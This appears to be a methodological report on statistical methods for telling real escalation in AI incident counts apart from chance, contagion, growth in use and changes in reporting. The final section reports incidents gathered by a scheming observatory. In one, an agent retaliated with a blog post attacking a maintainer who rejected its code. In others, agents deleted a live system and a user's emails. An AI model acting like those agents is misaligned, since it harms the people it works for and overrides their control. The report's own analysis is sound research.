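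That value is realistic for earthquakes. *ANADEF* (2026), a study of earthquake forecasting, estimates a ratio of 0.68 to 0.71, meaning that other earthquakes triggered about 70% of the recorded ones. Researchers have also applied the model to copycat violence, as in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026).

Cyberattacks are probably closer to AI misuse, but the estimates for them depend heavily on what else the model includes. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, fitted a Hawkes process to 2,528 attacks recorded in 2021 and got a branching ratio of 0.61. When they also let the publication of software vulnerabilities raise the attack rate, the ratio fell to 0.36 with the largest list of vulnerabilities. An attack leads to about 1.6 further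 attacks on the first estimate and about 0.6 on the second. Much of the apparent contagion was attackers reacting to the same published vulnerabilities. Even 0.36 is uncertain, because the list grew steadily, by about 49 vulnerabilities a day, and its estimated effect may partly reflect other changes in the background rate.

Gurjar and Camp (2026) had far more data in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, with 251 million alerts from a university's intrusion detection system. In a 1% sample, a Hawkes process fitted better than models without triggering. In the full data, the triggering mostly disappeared, and a rate that changed smoothly over time described the alerts better. Triggering was strongest when they counted alerts in one- or two-minute blocks and weakened quickly in longer blocks.

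A lasting rise in the rate can also look like triggering. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) reports that fitting a Hawkes process to events whose rate shifts, without any triggering, can give a branching ratio close to 1. An analyst who fits only a Hawkes model to an incident log could therefore attribute a real deterioration to triggering.

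There is almost no evidence about clustering in AI incidents. The only published attempt to model it seems to be by Abraham and colleagues, who considered Hawkes models but rejected them because their data were too sparse for reliable estimates.

### When the branching ratio rises

Suppose the background rate stays at one incident per 15 days, but jailbreaks start to spread more easily because users set up a forum to share them. If the branching ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average time between incidents falls from 7.5 days to 1.5. This lasting rise in the failure rate counts as escalation, even though the background rate hasn't changed. An analyst who removed the triggered incidents and tested the rest for a trend would miss it. Triggering is a reassuring explanation for a cluster only if the branching ratio is steady and well below 1.

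The rate also takes longer to settle as the ratio approaches 1. After a disturbance, the average rate returns to its long-run level over a typical time of *w*/(1 − *n*). With a memory time of seven days, that is two weeks at a ratio of 0.5 and ten weeks at 0.9. Clusters become larger and last longer, so it is harder to tell where one ends.

When the ratio is above 1, the rate has no stable level. At a ratio of 1.35 and the same memory time, the rate grows by 5% a day and doubles every two weeks. It keeps growing until something lowers the ratio, such as a patch or a shortage of new people to try the jailbreak.

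Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, points out that standard methods can't detect a temporary rise in the ratio above 1, because they assume the ratio is constant and below 1. He simulated event logs in which the ratio was 0.65, rose to 1.35 for eight memory times and then fell back. Fitting a single ratio to each log gave a median of 0.96, from which an analyst would conclude that the system was always close to the limit but never over it.

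His alternative, which estimates a separate ratio for each period, needs a lot of data. Even when the dates of the episode were known, it detected a ratio of 1.35 in 88% of logs if the episode lasted eight memory times, but in only 19% if it lasted two. By his formula, a 50% chance of detection requires about 56 incidents during the episode if the ratio is 1.35, and about 2,000 if it is 1.05. The example log has only twelve incidents in total, which is far too few. Failing to detect a ratio above 1 in a log like this is therefore no evidence that the ratio is below 1.

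The method can also distinguish triggering from an outside surge, because triggered events follow earlier ones at a typical delay and events in an outside surge don't. When Sornette used the data to select between the two explanations, the method detected 71% of the real triggering episodes and mistook a fivefold surge in the background rate for triggering in 0.5% of logs. But these tests assumed that the memory time was known. In a version that didn't include an outside surge as a possible explanation, assuming a memory time twice as long as the true one raised the false alarm rate to 34%. Nobody has measured how long it takes for one AI jailbreak to inspire the next.

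Sornette also analysed 135 cases from the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. Estimating a single branching ratio for the whole outbreak gave 1.77, which would mean the outbreak was still growing at the end. Estimating separate ratios for different periods showed that patients who fell ill between 17 and 27 May infected an average of 3.9 others, while those who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected almost nobody. New cases still kept rising until 1 June, because each infection took about 12 days to show up as the next case. Incidents can likewise keep rising for a while after a developer has stopped a jailbreak from spreading, if people report them late or misuse takes time to discover.

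### Records that separate the explanations

Health officials had traced who infected whom for 73% of the later MERS cases, and their records broadly agreed with the model. With a few dozen incidents, such records are more informative than any model of the incidents' dates. The table lists what an investigator would expect to find under each explanation.

| Explanation | Cause and model version | Users | Time stamps |
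|---|---|---|---|
| Chance run | Unrelated causes, versions in their usual proportions | No connection | Later incidents return to the old pace |
| One cause reported many times | The same failure in every entry | Several people describing one event | One time of occurrence, many report dates |
| Triggering | The same prompt or method, often across versions | Different people with a common source, such as a forum | Each incident follows an earlier one or a public post |
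| Lasting rise | Varied causes, often in one new version | No connection | A clear start, then a steady faster pace |

Model version is the easiest of these to use. Suppose a new release handles half of all sessions, and all seven incidents from day 88 onwards involve it. If both versions were equally prone to failure, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. This calculation is valid only if the team suspected the release before looking at the incidents, and if the seven incidents are independent, since seven reports of one failure would all involve the same version.

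Time stamps have to record both when the incident happened and when someone reported it, and they have to be precise enough to show whether one incident triggered another. Gurjar and Camp could detect triggering among intrusion alerts at a resolution of one minute but could hardly detect it at fifteen, so a log that gives only the day would not show automated attacks copying each other within the hour.

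More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A new release might have a weakness that makes a jailbreak possible, users might share the jailbreak, and journalists might report each case several times. An investigator should estimate how much each factor contributes to the cluster.

### Acting before the explanation is clear

Outbreak investigators routinely face this problem. *Defining Field Epidemiology*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), tells them to consider when their findings are sufficient for action. According to CDC's *Lesson 6*, control measures usually begin as soon as investigators know the source and how the disease spreads, which may be early or late in an investigation.

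An AI developer's decision depends on how much harm waiting would do. If the rate has tripled, another 30 days of observation means about four more incidents than normal. If triggering is instead making the rate grow by 5% a day from that tripled level, it means about twelve more than normal. Suppose the team thinks a run is equally likely to be chance or a tripling. Waiting then leads to an average of two extra incidents, so a temporary restriction that would prevent them is worth imposing at once if it does less harm than they would. Waiting may be reasonable for minor failures, but it seldom is for severe ones. The possibility of growth is a further reason to act early.

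Some measures help under several explanations for a cluster. If the incidents share a prompt, blocking it stops people from copying it and reduces failures caused by a weakness in a new release. If the cluster arose by chance, blocking the prompt does little harm. Withdrawing the release is more disruptive and helps only if the release caused the failures, so it requires better evidence or more serious harm.

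Acting early can make the cause harder to find. If a team blocks a prompt and withdraws a release on the same day, and the incidents stop, it won't know which measure worked or whether the run would have ended anyway. Withdrawing the release for half the users first would help answer that, but it would leave the other half exposed, which is hard to justify when the failures are severe.

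## More danger, more use or more reporting

Even a lasting rise in recorded incidents doesn't show that a system has become more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both break a raw count into the same three factors, which multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being recorded

Any one of these could triple the count on its own, and so could a 44% rise in all three.

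The last factor is itself a product of six rates, one for each stage of the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. That record has to reach someone who reports it, a database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents that reach each stage get through it, the database ends up with 1.6% of all incidents. Raising that share to 60% triples the result to 4.7%.

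### Tripled traffic in the example log

Suppose the example log comes from a large service that handled 1 million sessions a day until day 88 and 3 million a day afterwards. The first six intervals then average 14.7 million sessions and the last six average 14 million.

Like the Laplace test, CUSUM no longer detects a speed-up if the team measures intervals in sessions. With a baseline of one incident per 15 million sessions and a target of one per 5 million, only an interval shorter than 8.2 million sessions raises the score. The last six intervals are all longer than that (15, 12, 18, 9, 18 and 12 million sessions), so the score stays at zero. It reached 2.86 for the same incidents when the intervals were measured in days.

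### When the count matters more than the rate

An obvious objection is that three times as many people are now being harmed. The service was on course for 24 incidents a year and is now on course for 78, and the growth in traffic does not lessen the harm to the 54 additional victims. If one incident in 1,000 were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would have risen from 2.4% to 7.5%.

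The objection is right, so a team needs both numbers. The count per day helps it decide how many investigators to hire, how much to set aside for compensation, and whether to keep expanding. A developer that triples its traffic has to cut harm per session by two thirds just to keep the total where it was. The rate per session is the better guide to whether a release is faulty, whether a patch worked, or which of two products is safer to use. A team that rolled back the latest release because of the example log would probably be disappointed, since the rate per session gives no evidence that the release was at fault.

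More use usually brings more benefit too. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract any harm the AI system prevents by replacing something more dangerous. That is easier for self-driving cars, which replace human drivers, than for chatbots.

### Choosing a denominator

Sessions are just one way to measure exposure. Suppose instead that the example system is a coding agent, and a new version released on day 88 works longer on each request and takes many more, smaller steps. The table shows how the rate changes under four denominators, using the same twelve incidents.

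| Denominator | Daily amount before day 88 | Daily amount after day 88 | Incidents per unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200,000 | 200,000 | 3.1 times as high |
| Sessions | 1 million | 1 million | 3.1 times as high |
| Hours of autonomous work | 100,000 | 300,000 | About the same |
| Agent actions | 10 million | 60 million | About half as high |

These figures are all correct. A user who starts a session now faces three times the risk, because the agent does three times as much work unsupervised. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent has become more error-prone should look at the rate per hour. The rate per action is the least reliable of the four, since a developer can halve it by splitting each file edit into two steps.

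The best denominator for a failure rate counts the chances for that failure to occur. For deleted files, that might be the hours an agent has permission to delete them. For emotional dependence on a chatbot, the number of regular users makes more sense than the number of messages. With a broad denominator, the failure rate can appear to change when only the mix of uses has shifted. If the share of sessions involving medical questions rises from 1% to 3%, medical errors per session will triple even if the model answers each question as well as before.

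OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If users sent twice as many messages about other things, the share of messages would halve but the share of users would not change.

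A team should choose which measure of use to divide incidents by before an alarm, because afterwards it can nearly always find one that has grown fast enough to explain the problem away. Calculating two rates also takes little extra work. If incidents per session rise and incidents per hour don't, sessions have become longer.

For deliberate misuse, there may be no good denominator. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could count the people or firms that might be attacked, but that number hardly changes from year to year, so dividing by it would correct almost nothing.

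### Reports that arrive late

Recent weeks tend to look quiet because some of their incidents haven't been reported yet. For the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the average reporting delay was 170 days.

Suppose that in the example log, 30% of incidents less than ten days old have been reported, along with 60% of those 10 to 20 days old, 90% of those 20 to 30 days old, and all older ones. Two incidents occurred in each ten-day block of the last 30 days. On day 120 the team would on average know of 1.8 incidents from the first block, 1.2 from the second and 0.6 from the third, so incidents would seem to be declining during an escalation.

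*Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) defines *nowcasting* as estimating the final count for recent dates from the provisional reports. The simplest version divides each count by the share of reports that should have arrived, which here gives two incidents per block on average. With so few incidents, the estimate is very unstable. There is a 49% chance that neither of the two incidents in the latest block has been reported, which would make the estimate for that block zero, while a single report would make it 3.3.

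A steadier approach is to adjust the observation time down instead of the incident count up. Ten days with 90% of incidents reported, ten with 60% and ten with 30% count as 18 days of complete records. An average of 3.6 known incidents in 18 days gives the correct rate of one per five days. The same adjustment works for CUSUM. A day with no known incidents normally lowers the score by 0.133, but one from the past ten days should lower it by only 0.04, because most incidents from those days are still unreported.

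Disease researchers also have to choose which date to use. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project that files virus samples by collection date, because that date falls during the infection. Laboratories often report sequences weeks later, so the project asks forecasters to estimate the past 31 days as well as the next ten. Filing by report date would avoid the false drop in recent counts, but it would also spread a sudden change over several weeks.

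Nowcasting needs a good record of past delays. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) measured delays in a database of political violence by comparing weekly copies over 11 months to see when each event first appeared. An AI team that overwrites its incident log can't make this comparison later. The study also notes that nowcasting works only if analysts understand what causes the delays. If the example team made its reporting form easier to use, and the share of the newest incidents arriving within ten days rose from 30% to 60%, dividing by the old share would make the latest estimate twice as high as it should be. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) estimates the rate of events and the reporting probabilities together, and lets both depend on circumstances, but it still needs data from after the change.

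### Backlogs and batches in the AI Incident Database

Delays in the AI Incident Database are less regular. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's editor, Atherton (2026), reported 109 new entries for February to April 2026. The next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reported 148 for May to July. If entries followed a Poisson process with a constant rate, an increase at least this large would happen only about 2% of the time.

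The increase more likely reflects the database's working methods than a rise in harm. Atherton had been searching Balkan news intensively, and reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election then led him to work backwards through the country's local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Others came from older reports about chatbots and self-driving cars. Only 41 of the first 122 entries in the later batch describe events from those three months, and one is dated January 2020. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

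Sorting the entries by incident date removes part of the problem. But a country where an editor has searched for incidents will still show more of them than one where nobody has, and no delay model could predict which country an editor will search next. The safest course is probably to label entries from special searches and exclude them from any test for a change in rate.

### False change points

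A change in how people look for incidents can produce a sharp and lasting jump in the count, which is what a change-point scan is designed to find. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that picks AI incidents and hazards out of world news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD replaced older machine-learning methods with language models for the sorting in November 2024 and began relabelling earlier entries in the same way. Until the relabelling is finished, a scan could well find a change in November 2024 that reflects only the switch in methods.

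A new classifier distorts the failure count most when the failure is rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 1 million daily sessions are harmful. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest flags about 1,090 sessions a day. If an update raises the false flags to 0.2%, the total jumps to about 2,090, even though the service hasn't changed.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a better way to switch classifiers. The tracker uses a language model to label entries in the AI Incident Database, and its developers plan to relabel the full set with the new model and prompts. Running the old and new classifiers side by side for a month would also work, because it would show how many extra incidents the new one finds. Severity labels need particular care because a new reviewer could shift the severity trend even if the rules stay the same. When two experts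 independently rated ten incidents for MIT, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Changes in who reports can have the same effect, in either direction. Mengesha and colleagues examined a pooled record of data breaches in which the count for large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data. A new legal duty to report would be easier to allow for, because its start date is known in advance. New York's law on frontier AI developers takes effect in January 2027, and an agency that starts receiving reports under it should expect a jump for that reason alone.

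Changes in press interest have no clear date. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Atherton as saying that more media scrutiny is part of the reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that attention tends to grow along with use. Dividing the number of reports by use will not remove this effect, because each failure also becomes more likely to be recorded as use grows. The paper also predicts a bias in the other direction, as AI becomes routine and individual failures stop being news. The number of accounts that a developer bans for misuse has a similar problem, because it partly reflects how much the developer spends on finding them.

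The OECD compares incidents with news coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a talk on its monitor, reported that incidents were rising in number but stable relative to all AI events in the news. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page now reports that they have fallen as a share of AI news. This is a reason to doubt that the rising count reflects rising danger, but it is weak evidence that AI is getting safer, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much AI is used. If a stock market boom brought enough extra coverage of AI companies to double the total amount of AI news while incidents rose by half, the incident share would fall by a quarter. The monitor also counts hazards, which need not have harmed anyone; one entry from December 2026 concerns a plan to put a data centre into orbit.

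Shares can also mislead when an analyst compares types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that, as a proportion of coverage, some are growing, some are declining and some come and go. Since the proportions add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall just because another theme has grown.

A comparison series is more useful if it tracks interest in the same subject. *Scheming in the wild* found 4.9 times as many incidents on X in its last month as in its first, while posts discussing scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals) rose only 1.7-fold. If interest explains a 1.7-fold rise, a 2.9-fold rise remains. Growth in the use of AI agents probably explains some of that, and a growing habit of posting screenshots may explain some too.

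Another check is to compare severe incidents with minor ones. If people already report 90% of deaths but only 10% of near misses, more reporting can multiply recorded near misses several times but can raise recorded deaths by at most 11%. If both rise by the same factor, better reporting is probably not the cause.

### Comparing harm and exposure between two periods

Mengesha and colleagues offer the most complete method so far for separating harm from use in public data. They start with a precise question made of four parts, abbreviated SORT: the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to count, and the *timeframe*. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Because it states the opportunity, the analyst must choose a denominator at the start.

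The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best available evidence:

1. direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports
2. a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statements
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate, if the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 or they can't agree

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. The final step compares the trends and assigns one of four trajectories.

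| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The label "mitigating" can mislead. In the simple version of the grid, it includes cases where exposure rises and harm per exposure stays flat, so a harm could triple without any improvement in safety and still get this label. The more detailed version treats a change of less than about 5% as flat and calls such cases unclassifiable. These would include the example log with tripled traffic, whose rate per session rose by just under 5%.

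Mengesha and colleagues also could not classify three of the questions they tried: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. In each case they lacked reliable figures for harm, exposure or both.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case asks about conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many a year does a chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them? News-based records are almost useless for this. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and some of the 12 were safety tests or stories about whole groups of users. Mengesha and colleagues therefore combined partial sources:

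1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the US. Scaling up to include other chatbots gives 34 million US weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to the whole period. This gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
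3. From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%, so the trajectory is Mitigating, even though the second year had 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the first.

Mengesha and colleagues allowed for each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values within roughly those limits and classified each draw. With these inputs, about 82% of draws come out as Mitigating and 14% as Escalating. Because the direction of the trend is also uncertain, the method then scales both figures down and moves the difference to Unclassifiable. The published weights are 58.6% Mitigating, 9.8% Escalating and 31.6% Unclassifiable.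 Even on the study's own assumptions, 9.8% understates the probability that chatbots became more dangerous per conversation.

### Assumptions behind the falling rate

The harm and exposure estimates use the same user numbers and 0.15% figure. If either input is wrong, the estimates move together and the harmful share hardly changes. The simulation treats their errors as independent, so it includes uncertainty that mostly cancels out. The classification depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of 60%, 20% and 8%.

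Those shares come from tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult, and OpenAI says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so the real number of harmful conversations is probably much lower than 4 million. The scores also depend on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsafe responses to a different set of deliberately hard prompts about self-harm fell from 12.6% to 6.7% between the August and October models.

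Mengesha and colleagues reply that a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. If tests always overstate the failure rate threefold, the trend is still correct. The argument fits the later part of 2025 fairly well. OpenAI estimates that its October update cut undesirable responses about self-harm in real use by 65%, close to the 60% reduction implied by the assumed fall from 20% to 8%.

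The evidence for the earlier part is weaker. A drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but the clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, found only 52% fewer undesirable answers. If the true improvement was 52% and all of it came in October, the harmful share for 2025 would be about 49% instead of 33%. The rate would still have fallen, but by much less.

The method also can't detect a rise and fall within one period, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, and their own case contains one. Monthly figures calculated from the same inputs rise from about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 to 600,000 in July 2025, then fall back to 130,000 in December 2025. The annual totals show only a rise of two thirds. The timing of the fall comes from the assumed dates of the model updates, so the monthly figures illustrate what annual totals can miss and don't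 measure what happened.

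## Trials on public records of AI incidents

Two groups have tried to measure changes in the rate of AI incidents from public records. Abraham and colleagues took press reports about self-driving cars and deepfakes, corrected them for delays, use and media attention, and looked for change points. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which counts incidents that people post on X. Its July 2026 figure of more than 300 incidents made the news.

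### Six phases for a kind of incident

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on late and incomplete case counts, and health agencies often declared what phase an outbreak was in without knowing its exact rate. Abraham and colleagues propose declaring phases in the same way for each kind of AI incident.

| Phase | Meaning | Rule for assigning a month |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | No incidents |
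| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a low rate | Low and rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Rising, at any level |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady high rate | High and not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents persist, but controls contain them | Middling and not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | Few incidents, because controls work | Low and not rising |

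The analysis has five steps:

1. Raise the counts for recent months to allow for late reports.
2. Divide by a measure of use.
3. Remove the part of the count that Google searches on the subject can predict.
4. Look for changes, using PELT or a hidden Markov model.
5. Assign a phase from the level and the recent slope.

A *hidden Markov model* assumes that the system is in one of several unobserved states each month. Each state has its own typical count, and the system moves between states with fixed probabilities. The analyst uses the counts to estimate how likely each state is in each month.

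The phase names describe causes, such as whether controls work, but the rules use only incident counts. For self-driving cars, the average month had 0.62 incidents, so a month with one incident scores 0.44 standard deviations above average. The paper gives 0.3 as the line between "mitigated" and "unmitigated", which would make 39 months unmitigated and none mitigated. Its published results have 13 unmitigated and 26 mitigated months, which fits a line at 0.5. Those 26 months had one incident each, which is very little evidence about whether controls work, but their label changes depending on whether the line is 0.3 or 0.5.

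### Self-driving cars: press reports against official ones

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Almost no other kind of AI incident has official records like these to check other sources against. Abraham and colleagues compared 793 official collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, all taken from press reports.

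The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised this to 0.20 at best, which could easily be chance. When the analysts assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.062. (The stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, contains only 74 months, so it is unclear exactly which months the comparison covers.)

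The phases from the database and the official record could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months and the official record put no month in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. They agreed in a third of the other 39 months.

Small counts also limit the correlation. Suppose official collisions average nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and the press reports one in twelve at random. Even with this unbiased coverage, the correlation would be about 0.45. The observed 0.12 is well below that, so small counts probably don't fully explain it.

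Another reason is that the two records count different things. The press-based set includes Teslas, which had a human driver supervising, and crashes in other states. It even includes a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. The comparison therefore reflects differences in scope as well as the quality of press coverage.

The clearest failure concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's officially recorded collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and PELT detected a change in that series in the same month. But the average level in the press record rose slightly over the following six months because the case attracted so much coverage. The analysts had not corrected the car data for media attention, reasoning that bursts of coverage are short and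 do not systematically bias reporting.

The change-point methods did little better on the full series. PELT found five changes in the official record, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. It found three in the press record, two of which (February 2021 and November 2024) matched changes in the official record. Three dates placed at random would produce two exact matches only about 1% of the time, so the records may share some signal. But November 2024 is close to the end of the press data, where the correction for late reports has the most influence. The analysts also chose PELT's penalty partly to make its change points line up with known events, so any alignment with those events is weak evidence.

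The hidden Markov model provided almost no new information. It had six states to match the six phases, but the monthly count took only five values, from zero to four. Each fitted state matched a single value, so the model in effect repeated the count.

### Has the rate per mile fallen?

Between December 2020 and November 2024, self-driving cars covered 23.4 million miles in California, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. A straight line fitted to the monthly rates falls by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years.

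The p-value is 0.27, so a slope at least this steep would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the rate had not changed. The 95% range for the slope includes a rise of about 0.9 per million miles over the same period. Abraham and colleagues think the result suggests that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the data do not establish that the rate fell. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

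The direction of the trend in the raw count depends on how incidents are dated. The count rises by about 44% every three years (p = 0.007) when incidents are filed under the date they happened, but falls when the same incidents are filed under the date of the report.

### Expert judgment and hindsight

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no model of this kind is good enough on its own, and that a panel of experts should declare the phase, using the models as one input. There is a good case for a panel because a person who reads the reports can see that a crash involved a Tesla with a driver, or that a company has taken its cars off the road. When there are only a few dozen incidents, such details are more informative than the dates.

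They demonstrate the approach by reading the press reports themselves, excluding Teslas and the official data. They identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion (dated from a crash in June 2022), and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

This is a weak test because the analysts already knew the outcome and had just studied the official record. Even so, the official change points nearest to the two Cruise dates fall six months and two months before them. The analysts also assumed that no company makes its cars more dangerous, so any change in incidents must come from the number of miles driven. A panel that assumed this could never detect a faulty software release. The paper acknowledges that its dates mark changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

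A fairer test would give several panels the press reports up to a certain month, ask each panel to declare a phase, and only then show them the official record. This test would be worth running before anyone relies on such declarations, because the public takes them seriously. For example, in early 2026 the AI Incident Database's editor wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a headline in *The Guardian* attributed the claim to a "study".

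### Deepfakes and the break of March 2022

Nobody keeps an official count of deepfake incidents. Abraham and colleagues used 296 from the AI Incident Database, dated March 2017 to September 2025.

They measured exposure by GitHub stars, bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site give to projects they like. They added up the stars of eight deepfake programs, halved the weight of each star every 24 months, and rescaled the total to run from 10 to 100. This measures interest among programmers better than it measures use. Someone who makes a thousand deepfakes adds one star or none, and commercial deepfake apps aren't counted. The scale also limits growth in measured exposure to tenfold.

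A regression predicted each month's incidents from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth time trend. PELT then searched the regression's residuals for changes. It placed the main break in March 2022, after which the level stayed high for all 43 remaining months. The database recorded an average of 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in the 20 months before the break and 6.5 a month after it.

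The rate of incidents clearly rose, but the date of the rise is uncertain. When the analysts allowed more change points, the rate averaged 0.7 incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, then jumped to 6.7 in January 2023. The break in March 2022 therefore depends on a handful of incidents and on how one treats months with none. The formula takes the logarithm of the monthly count, which is undefined at zero. Most months before 2022 had no incidents, so the early part of the series depends on the number substituted for zero.

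The paper links the break to the mainstream release of Roop and FaceFusion, two free face-swapping programs. Roop appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion in August 2023, so neither can have caused a change in March 2022 or the jump in January 2023. They may have helped keep the number of incidents high afterwards.

### Can sensitivity checks replace an official record?

Abraham and colleagues argue that the deepfake result is sound because it holds when the method changes. They varied how fast stars lose weight, PELT's penalty, the thresholds for each phase and the amount of overdispersion in the regression. Nearly every reasonable setting gave a low early period and a high later one. The date of the main break was less stable, and ranged from September 2021 to January 2023 depending on the settings.

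These checks can show that a result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, but they can't detect a data error that affects every version of the analysis. If journalists became more interested in deepfakes in 2022 in a way that Google searches don't capture, the analysis would show a rise at every setting. In the car data, the main conclusions also held at every setting the analysts tried, but the phases matched the official record hardly better than chance.

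The choice of overdispersion parameter is especially suspect. The regression fitted best with a value of 0.5, but the analysts used 1.5 because lower values left too little variation for PELT to analyze. By their figures, the data are about 200,000 times as likely under the better-fitting value. They report that the break appears with either value, which is reassuring, but it is risky to choose a model because it leaves more for the next step to find.

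The measure of exposure can also produce strange labels. From February to September 2025, the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series. In the version with more change points, the rules label this period "rare, mitigated" because the star index had grown so much.

The paper's most encouraging finding for policy is that deepfake risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002), but the comparison involves far too few incidents to attribute the fall to TikTok. It covers three months on either side of the change, and at the rates of that time, the expected number of incidents in each three-month window was less than one.

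### Finding incidents on X

The observatory's method avoids some of the delays and biases of press reports by going directly to users. *Scheming in the wild* describes the prototype, which covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Search X for posts that mention AI, include a word suggesting deception or alarm, and contain an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
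| A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts below 5 drop out | 895 reports |
| The researchers merge reports of the same incident | 698 incidents |

The incident with the highest score, 8, involved an AI agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, a coding agent deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student work. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and according to the paper, some of the worst cases may have been mistakes rather than scheming.

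A score of 5 means the post shows clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and scheming or something like it is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. If the model had scored every incident one point lower, only 182 would have remained, so a small change in how it scores borderline posts could change the count a lot.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their combined rating was 0.77. These results are reassuring about the average score, but the researchers picked Claude as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which slightly inflates its figure. The sample is also too small to show whether the scoring stayed equally strict as the kinds of post changed.

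### Removing duplicates

Duplicates were a serious problem. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 reports, all within 17 days. Without merging, these reports would have looked like a sudden escalation.

The researchers first grouped reports with similar wording, which left 809 groups. They then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were at least loosely similar, which reduced the total to 690. A final check of every group with three or more posts split some groups and merged others, bringing the total to 698. The paper describes this check as manual, but its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool.

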